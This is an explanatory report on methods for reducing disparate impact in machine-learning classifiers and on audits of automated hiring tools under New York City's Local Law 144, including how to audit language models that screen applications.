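Repairing one feature at a time can leave combinations of features that reveal a person's group. After repair, income and debt might each have the same distribution for women and men, yet rise together only among men. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore repair all the features in a record together, using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change.

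One method matches women's records with men's to minimise the average squared distance between matched records. Because the groups differ in size, one record may have to be split among several partners. Both records in each pair then move to a point between them, closer to the one from the larger group. The resulting distribution, called the Wasserstein barycentre, is the same for women and men, so every classifier applied to it has a ratio of 1. Del Barrio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the accuracy lost. This limit grows with the distance the records move, and the barycentre minimises it, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

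They also found a flaw in partial repair. Suppose a feature lies between 2 and 3 for men and between −3 and −2 for women. Moving every value 80% of the way to the common distribution puts men between 0 and 1 and women between −1 and 0, so the sign still identifies the group. Their alternative, random repair, moves a randomly chosen share of people all the way and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving 80% of people limits the gap between selection rates to 20 percentage points for any classifier.

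They tested these methods on Adult with two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest (which combines many decision trees):

| | Logistic regression: error | Random forest: error |
|---|---|---|
| No repair (ratios 0.50 and 0.48) | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Random repair to the 0.8 level | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Earlier partial repair to the 0.8 level | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Full repair with split records (ratio 1) | 20.8% | 20.5% |

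Full repair added about three errors among 2,500 test records for the logistic regression. The random forest started out more accurate and lost more accuracy. Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult would be wrong about 24% of the time, and full repair removed roughly half of the forest's advantage over that rule. These figures may overstate the loss of accuracy, because del Barrio and colleagues repaired only the test records and did not retrain the classifiers.

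All these repairs require knowing each new applicant's group. In the test-score example, the man gains 125 points and the woman loses 125, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each sex.

### Constraints and penalties during training

Another approach uses the protected attribute in training but not when making decisions. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, explain why developers cannot simply add the ratio to the training objective. A small change in the model's weights leaves the ratio unchanged until somebody crosses the cut-off, when it jumps. Training algorithms need a measure that changes gradually. They use the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the cut-off:

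(1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) × d(xᵢ)

Here sᵢ is person i's group, s̄ is the average of S, and d(xᵢ) is the distance, positive for approvals and negative for refusals. One version finds the most accurate model whose covariance stays within a chosen limit. Another minimizes the covariance while limiting the loss of accuracy. This resembles the legal idea that an employer should cause no more disparity than its business requires.

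Zero covariance means that the two groups have the same average signed distance from the cut-off, but their selection rates can still differ. Suppose nine women have a distance of −1 and one has +9, while five men have −1 and five have +1. Both averages are zero, but the classifier approves 10% of women and 50% of men. Zafar and colleagues found that lowering the covariance raised the ratio in their experiments, but they had no general formula connecting the two.

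Zafar and colleagues' experiments also show that a higher ratio can come from treating the advantaged group worse. In a data set on whether a bank's customers would take a deposit account, the youngest and oldest customers had the higher rate of positive predictions. The constrained classifier narrowed the disparity only by withdrawing positive predictions from these customers, because this reduced accuracy the least. They added a version that protects people who already have a favourable decision, but it was less accurate at the same ratio.

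Risser and colleagues replaced the covariance with a penalty that compares the whole distribution of scores. If Q₀(t) and Q₁(t) are the scores at rank t among women and men, the penalty is

W = ∫₀¹ (Q₀(t) − Q₁(t))² dt

This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. It compares the median woman's score with the median man's, and does the same at every other rank. When it is zero, every cut-off gives a ratio of 1. The training objective is the prediction error plus λ × W, and a larger λ gives more weight to parity. On Adult, the results for sex were:

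| | Accuracy | Reported ratio | High earners recognised (women, men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 82% | 0.37 | 64%, 73% |
| Neural network with the penalty | 78% | 0.68 | 83%, 85% |
| Covariance method, limiting missed high earners | 79% | 0.64 | 43%, 42% |
| Covariance method, aiming for parity | 66% | 0.95 | 83%, 81% |

The two methods that reached ratios of 0.64 and 0.68 made different kinds of errors. The covariance method identified fewer than half of the high earners, while the penalised network identified most of them but produced more false positives. The network's error rates imply that it predicted a high income for about 27% of women and 43% of men, up from 11% and 36% without the penalty, so part of the rise in the ratio came from predicting high incomes more often for both groups. The last method's accuracy of 66% is lower than the roughly 75% achieved by predicting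 a low income for everyone.

Raising the ratio can also improve accuracy when the labels are biased. In Risser and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled digits, the penalty raised the ratio on correctly labelled test images from 0.86 to 0.96. In the group with the mislabelled training images, the network recognised 91% of the digits 5 to 9, up from 83%. Overall accuracy rose by one point in that group and fell by one point in the other. Measured against the biased training labels, however, accuracy in the affected group fell from 100% to 94%.

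### A separate cut-off for each group

The simplest method changes the cut-offs without retraining the model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that this is also the most accurate way to reach any chosen ratio, if the scores are the true probabilities given a person's features and group.

If an applicant repays with probability p, approval is the correct decision with probability p and refusal with probability 1 − p. Switching from refusal to approval therefore loses 1 − 2p correct decisions on average, which is 0.10 for a score of 0.45 and 0.60 for a score of 0.20. To approve more women while losing the fewest correct decisions, the bank should start with the highest-scoring women it now refuses. To approve fewer men, it should start with the lowest-scoring men it now approves. This proves that each group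 ends up with a single cut-off.

Lipton and colleagues compared separate cut-offs with the covariance method on five public data sets. The accuracy in the last column applies to both methods:

| Data set and groups | Ratio in the labels | Ordinary classifier (accuracy) | Covariance method | Separate cut-offs | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, by sex | 0.36 | 0.31 (85%) | 0.29 | 0.53 | 85% |
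| Bank marketing, by marriage | 0.72 | 0.82 (89%) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 89% |
| Credit default, by sex | 0.86 | 0.88 (82%) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 74% |
| Staff leaving, by marriage | 0.65 | 0.65 (87%) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 86% |
| Customers leaving, by marriage | 0.60 | 0.49 (80%) | 0.84 | 1.00 | 79% |

The comparison also adds to the evidence on amplification. The ordinary classifier's ratio was below the data ratio on two of the five data sets, about equal to it on one, and above it on the other two. (Some of these labels, such as default, are not favourable outcomes, so the ratios compare rates of positive predictions.)

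The covariance method caused the low accuracy on the credit data, where it also lowered the ratio. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the method's approximations. In a 2019 version of *Fairness Constraints*, the covariance method and separate cut-offs had closer results on Adult, where both could use sex when making decisions. Ordinary logistic regression was 84.6% accurate and made positive predictions for 8% of women and 26% of men. The covariance method reduced the gap to 9 points with 83.9% accuracy, and separate cut-offs reduced it to 7 points with 84.0% accuracy. Using separate cut-offs to reduce the gap to 1 point lowered accuracy to 82.8%.

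### Within-group harm and the legal difficulty

A classifier that is not given sex at decision time can equalise selection rates by favouring people with traits more common among women. Lipton and colleagues show this with invented hiring data in which past hiring depended only on work experience, men had more experience, and women had longer hair. The covariance method brought the hiring rates close together by rewarding long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men with much less.

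Lipton and colleagues found a milder version in real records from about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Women and men had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers created a disparity by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly. When the researchers applied the covariance method, 43 applicants in the test half lost their places, including five women whose records looked more like men's.

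*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. This puts women who apply to work in male-dominated subfields at a disadvantage, so the method may discourage the changes it is meant to support.

In the admissions data, the covariance method and separate cut-offs differed little at the same accuracy, with ratios of 0.776 and 0.783 respectively. But 0.776 was the highest ratio the covariance method could reach, while separate cut-offs could reach about 1 with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Separate cut-offs also keep the order of applicants within each group, and a bank that only lowers the women's cut-off doesn't reject any woman it would otherwise have approved. The case for separate cut-offs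 therefore depends at least as much on how they treat individuals as on accuracy.

Their legal position is much weaker, because a woman and a man with the same score can receive different decisions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them to adjust the scores on those grounds, which seems to cover repair too.

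Methods that ignore the group at decision time avoid explicitly treating groups differently, but Lipton and colleagues doubt that the law should favor them over separate cut-offs for each group. If the other features fully reveal sex, a flexible enough model can reproduce separate cut-offs exactly. Developers would then have a reason to add features that predict only sex. After Ricci v. DeStefano and the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, an employer who trains a model to change its racial results could face a claim of intentional discrimination with either method. The law still discourages separate cut-offs more strongly, even though they are more accurate and transparent.

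### Restoring the data ratio, reaching 0.8 or reaching 1

The trade-off also depends on the developer's target, which might be only to undo the classifier's amplification, to pass the four-fifths threshold, or to equalise the selection rates.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 male applicants, half with a score of 0.8 and half with 0.2. It also has 1,000 female applicants, of whom 300 score 0.8, 100 score 0.45, 100 score 0.35 and 500 score 0.06. If the scores are accurate, 500 men and 350 women would repay, so the data ratio is 0.70. A cut-off of 0.5 approves 500 men and 300 women, a ratio of 0.60. The cheapest way to raise it is to lower the women's cut-off:

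| Target | Women approved | Correct decisions lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ratio 0.60) | 300 | 0 | 81.5% |
| Data ratio (0.70) | 350 | 5 | 81.25% |
| Four fifths (0.80) | 400 | 10 | 81.0% |
| Parity (1.00) | 500 | 40 | 79.5% |

Restoring the data ratio takes 50 more approvals, all for women with a score of 0.45, and each reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.10 on average. Parity takes 200 more approvals, half of them for women with a score of 0.35, where the loss per approval is three times as large. If scores are spread evenly below the cut-off, the total loss grows with the square of the number of extra approvals.

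Restoring the data ratio usually involves the smallest tradeoff because it usually requires the smallest increase in the classifier's ratio. If the data ratio is above 0.8, as in the credit data, reaching 0.8 would require a smaller increase. If the classifier does not amplify the disparity, restoring the data ratio requires no change.

On the Adult dataset, undoing the amplification appears to reduce accuracy very little, unlike raising the ratio to 0.8, as Besse and colleagues tried. Lipton and colleagues reached a ratio of 0.53 with no loss of accuracy at two decimal places. Given that result, a bank would have difficulty using accuracy to defend a ratio of 0.31.

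Accuracy weighs all mistakes equally, but lenders rarely do. If a default costs a bank four times as much as a missed good loan, its best cut-off is 0.8, and approving someone with a score of 0.45 is no longer a small loss. The same method still works, but the extra approvals that cost the bank least are now those of women scoring just below 0.8.

### Searching for a less disparate model

Sometimes another model reduces the disparity without any loss. In a lawsuit, such a model could be the less discriminatory alternative that a plaintiff has to identify. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a statistical test for whether one exists:

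1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to search for a model that looks both more accurate for each group and less disparate than the current one.
3. Use the other part to test whether these improvements are statistically significant.
4. Repeat with several random divisions, and conclude at the 5% level that a better model exists only if the median p-value is below 0.025.

The repetition protects against an analyst who keeps splitting the data until one split gives the desired answer. If the results were independent, ten attempts at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Results from the same data are correlated, so the real risk is lower, but a median is still much harder to manipulate than a single result.

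Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose 3% of its patients for extra care. Across seven divisions of the data, the chosen Black patients averaged 6.3 to 6.9 chronic illnesses in the following year and the chosen white patients averaged 5.0 to 5.3, so Black patients had to be sicker to be chosen. When a random forest trained to predict illness chose the patients, the averages were 7.4 to 7.9 for Black patients and 7.3 to 7.4 for white patients. It found sicker patients in both groups and nearly closed the gap. The test supported a reduction of up to 64% in the disparity with no loss of accuracy for either group.

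This disparity is a difference in average illness, so we can't tell from the result how the ratio of selection rates would change, though the same test can use selection rates. Much of the improvement probably came from the choice of label, since the hospital's algorithm predicted the cost of care and the new one predicted illness. When Auerbach and colleagues defined accuracy by the cost of care, they could not establish that a better model existed. Whether a disparity is necessary can therefore depend on which goal the organisation is allowed to claim.

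A failed search is weak evidence that no better model exists, because the developer may have tried too few models or had too little data to detect the improvement.

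## Audits of systems in use

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, has required employers in the city to publish disparate impact ratios for some of the software they use to choose among job applicants. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring systems. The published audits provide incomplete evidence about the ratio outside research data sets.

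### What New York requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or a promotion. It applies only if the employer relies heavily on the tool, so two employers with identical software can have different obligations. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), defines heavy reliance as using the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

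An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

This is the disparate impact ratio with the most successful group as the comparison, as in the federal Guidelines. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a very low one unless another discrimination law forbids it.

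DCWP illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a tool that screens résumés. The lowest ratio in each comparison is:

| Comparison | Lowest group | Highest group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 47.0% (555 of 1,181) | Men, 48.0% | 0.98 |
| Race or ethnicity | Black applicants, 43.6% (170 of 390) | White applicants, 51.7% | 0.84 |
| Combination | Native American women, 41.2% (7 of 17) | White men, 52.2% | 0.79 |

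The only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 people, less than 1% of the total. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so this audit could be published with no ratio below 0.8. The auditor would still have to publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to drop the 2% exemption because it removes some of the groups most exposed to bias. They work for Eticas, which sells such audits. There is a statistical case for the exemption, since one more success among the 17 women would raise their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But publishing the ratio with a confidence interval would show that uncertainty without leaving the group out.

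For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this unrealistic because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The audit would report a ratio of 0.85, wherever the employer set its cut-off. But the ratio of women's to men's interview rates would be 0.70 if the employer interviewed only the top tenth of candidates, and 0.62 if it interviewed only the top fiftieth.

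### What employers have published

The city keeps no central register of audits, so researchers have had to search employers' websites. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University each spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Only 11 employers had posted both.

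The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

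Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Much of the difference arises because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits. Wright and colleagues' 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, and as many as nine of those reports could have contained a low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues' later sample was also much larger.

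All the low ratios in the later sample came from comparing groups by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's. In the rest, the most and least successful groups varied with no clear pattern.

Chance must account for some of the 53% figure. An audit can compare 14 combinations of race and sex with whichever has the highest selection rate. If each combination had 100 candidates and a true selection rate of 50%, the lowest ratio would still be below 0.8 more than 90% of the time. The figure is therefore poor evidence that half of these tools treat groups differently.

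Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in those interviews had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

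Employers may plausibly withhold audits with low ratios, because a lawsuit that uses a published ratio as evidence could cost far more than the fines. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, although Wright and colleagues could not establish why. The published ratios probably make hiring tools look better than they are, but nobody can say by how much without the missing audits.

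### Missing groups and borrowed data

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had provided it. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range of possible rates for each group. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

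s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

DCWP's invented example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race, and without them the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, with the white rate held fixed. On the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

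Auditors could narrow these ranges by also publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 120 of the 250, the possible ratio for Black applicants would run from 0.63 to 1.10.

The source of the data is another weakness. About 75% of the reports used records from a tool's actual use, while 16% used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores have an expected ratio of 1 for any tool, so such an audit does not measure how the tool treats applicants.

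Auditors may also pool records from several employers. Suppose one employer selects 10% of both women and men, and a second selects 50% of both. If 800 women and 200 men apply to the first, and 200 women and 800 men apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 18% for women and 42% for men. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although each employer has a ratio of 1. Pooling can also hide a disparity at one employer when the others have better results. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from four employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, that seemed to repeat results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included.

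Even a perfect audit of a screening tool covers only one step in hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that it cannot show who gets an offer after later tests and interviews. The disparate impact ratios of successive steps multiply. If the ratio for women relative to men is 0.90 for the screening tool, 0.85 for interviews and 0.90 for final offers, each ratio is above the four-fifths threshold, but women receive offers at 0.69 times the men's rate.

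### Enforcement up to late 2026

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. DCWP had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

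These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.) The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. DCWP cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

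WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner (Sam Levine), a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and it advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, from October, reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department must divide its attention between hiring tools, personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions, but it is moving towards more enforcement while the federal government retreats from enforcing disparate-impact rules. More enforcement would mainly produce more and better audits, but it would not force employers to raise their ratios, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

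### Auditing language models that read applications

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that legal demands for AI audits in the United States and Europe often leave unclear what an audit is. An audit is harder to define for a general-purpose language model, which can rate a résumé for one employer and summarise it for another. A rating that outweighs every other criterion would seem to bring the model under New York City's Local Law 144. A written summary may influence a recruiter just as much, but it is a poor fit for the city's definition, which refers to a score, tag, recommendation or ranking.

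An auditor can change only the name on an application, or another sign of the applicant's group, and compare the model's answers. Besse and colleagues did much the same when they switched the sex on the Adult records. The auditor can also run the model on a real pool of applicants whose groups are known. Only this second test measures the disparate impact ratio that a population would face.

Suppose a model recommends everyone with an unbroken employment record, and 80% of the men in a pool have one but only 50% of the women do. Changing the names doesn't change the model's answers, yet the ratio in the pool is 0.625. Now suppose the model also recommends one in ten of the remaining women because of their names. A name test would show a bias in favour of women, while the ratio in the pool would be 0.69. The two results are consistent because the name test leaves out the difference in employment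 records.

Name tests are still useful because they can show that the name itself affects the model's answers. If only the name changes and the answers change systematically, the name is the cause. Such a test is closer to the legal question of disparate treatment than to that of disparate impact.

An audit's results depend heavily on which applications the auditor uses. Suppose a model scores résumés out of 100, takes two points off for a woman's name, and recommends anyone above 70. If every résumé would score 90 before the deduction, the model recommends everyone and the ratio is 1. If the scores before the deduction are spread evenly between 65 and 75, it recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.60. Publishing the scores as well as the recommendations would reveal the two-point penalty in both audits.

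The same distinction applies to loans, but most US lenders outside the mortgage business would have to guess applicants' race to test a model on real applications.

A ratio for a language model also applies only to the version, prompt and cut-off that were tested. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble comparing audits from 2023 and 2024 because the reports often did not identify the version of the tool. An employer that changes its prompt or adopts a new version should repeat the test, even if the annual audit is not yet due.

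### Comparing a tool with its training data or with recruiters

Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare groups with one another, but it does not require them to compare the tool with anything else. The city requires "historical data" where enough exist, but it defines them as data that an employer collected while using the tool, which excludes recruiters' decisions from before the tool was introduced. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor may add a comparison with those earlier decisions, but an employer does not have to pay for it.

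Galdon Clavell and González Sendino go further in their company's fuller audits, which focus on how bias changes between the training or input data and the tool's output. They argue that a client whose data inherit bias should at least aim to improve on those data. This standard is close to the rule against amplification but a little stricter, because it calls for improvement. They give no results, so their account does not show how often hiring tools amplify a disparity.

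Auditors also compare the people a company hires with the city's population, using census data. The disparate impact ratio instead compares selection rates among applicants. If women are 30% of applicants and 30% of those selected, the ratio is 1, but women still make up a much smaller share of the new employees than of the city's population. This gap may come from who applies, which no change to the screening tool would fix.

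Lack of access is the main obstacle to checking a tool against its training data. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that typically neither the employer nor its auditor can access the vendor's data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could require access through an interface that lets auditors run any test they like without seeing the model's parameters.

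Auditors could use such an interface to compute the classifier ratio on new applicants, but not the data ratio. To let them compute the data ratio, the vendor could publish the number of people in each group of the training data and how many in each group had the favourable label. These totals would not disclose anyone's record if the groups were large enough, and an independent auditor could check them against the original data.

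Comparing a tool with human decisions is also difficult. No law requires employers to disclose bias among their human reviewers, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for a tool cannot know whether asking for a human reviewer would help. Wright and colleagues want employers to report on human review too. But old personnel files may not record applicants' groups, and the applicant pool may have changed since recruiters made the decisions in those files.

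A general-purpose language model adds a further difficulty, because it learned from a vast collection of text and not from a single set of hiring decisions. It has no obvious data ratio. As with the FitBERT model's pronouns, the verdict depends on the reference. Suppose a tool has a ratio of 0.75 among this year's applicants:

| Reference | Ratio | What the tool appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in a vendor's training data | 0.85 | Widen the disparity |
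| Recruiters' decisions about last year's applicants | 0.65 | Narrow it |
| Recruiters' decisions about this year's applicants | 0.80 | Widen it |

The recruiters' disparate impact ratio may have risen only because this year's applicants were different. An employer that compared the tool with last year's decisions would then credit the tool with an improvement caused by the change in applicants.

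For an employer deciding whether to replace recruiters with a tool, the most useful comparison is with those recruiters' decisions on the same applicants. The tool could score applicants for a few months while the recruiters make the real decisions without seeing the scores. The employer would then set the tool's cut-off so that it selects as many people as the recruiters did, and compare their disparate impact ratios with a paired test. This works for language models as well as specialised tools. The trial has to take place before the tool influences decisions, because afterwards the records partly reflect the tool.

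The parallel trial would show whether the tool widens the disparity in the employer's own decisions, but the recruiters may be biased or wrong. To find out whether the tool or the recruiters choose better, the employer also needs evidence of how people perform, including some whom only one of the two would have picked. It could interview or hire a random sample of the people on whom they disagree. Sometimes the evidence already exists. Burrows describes a case in which the EEOC won relief in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, although many of them had already worked successfully as truck drivers.
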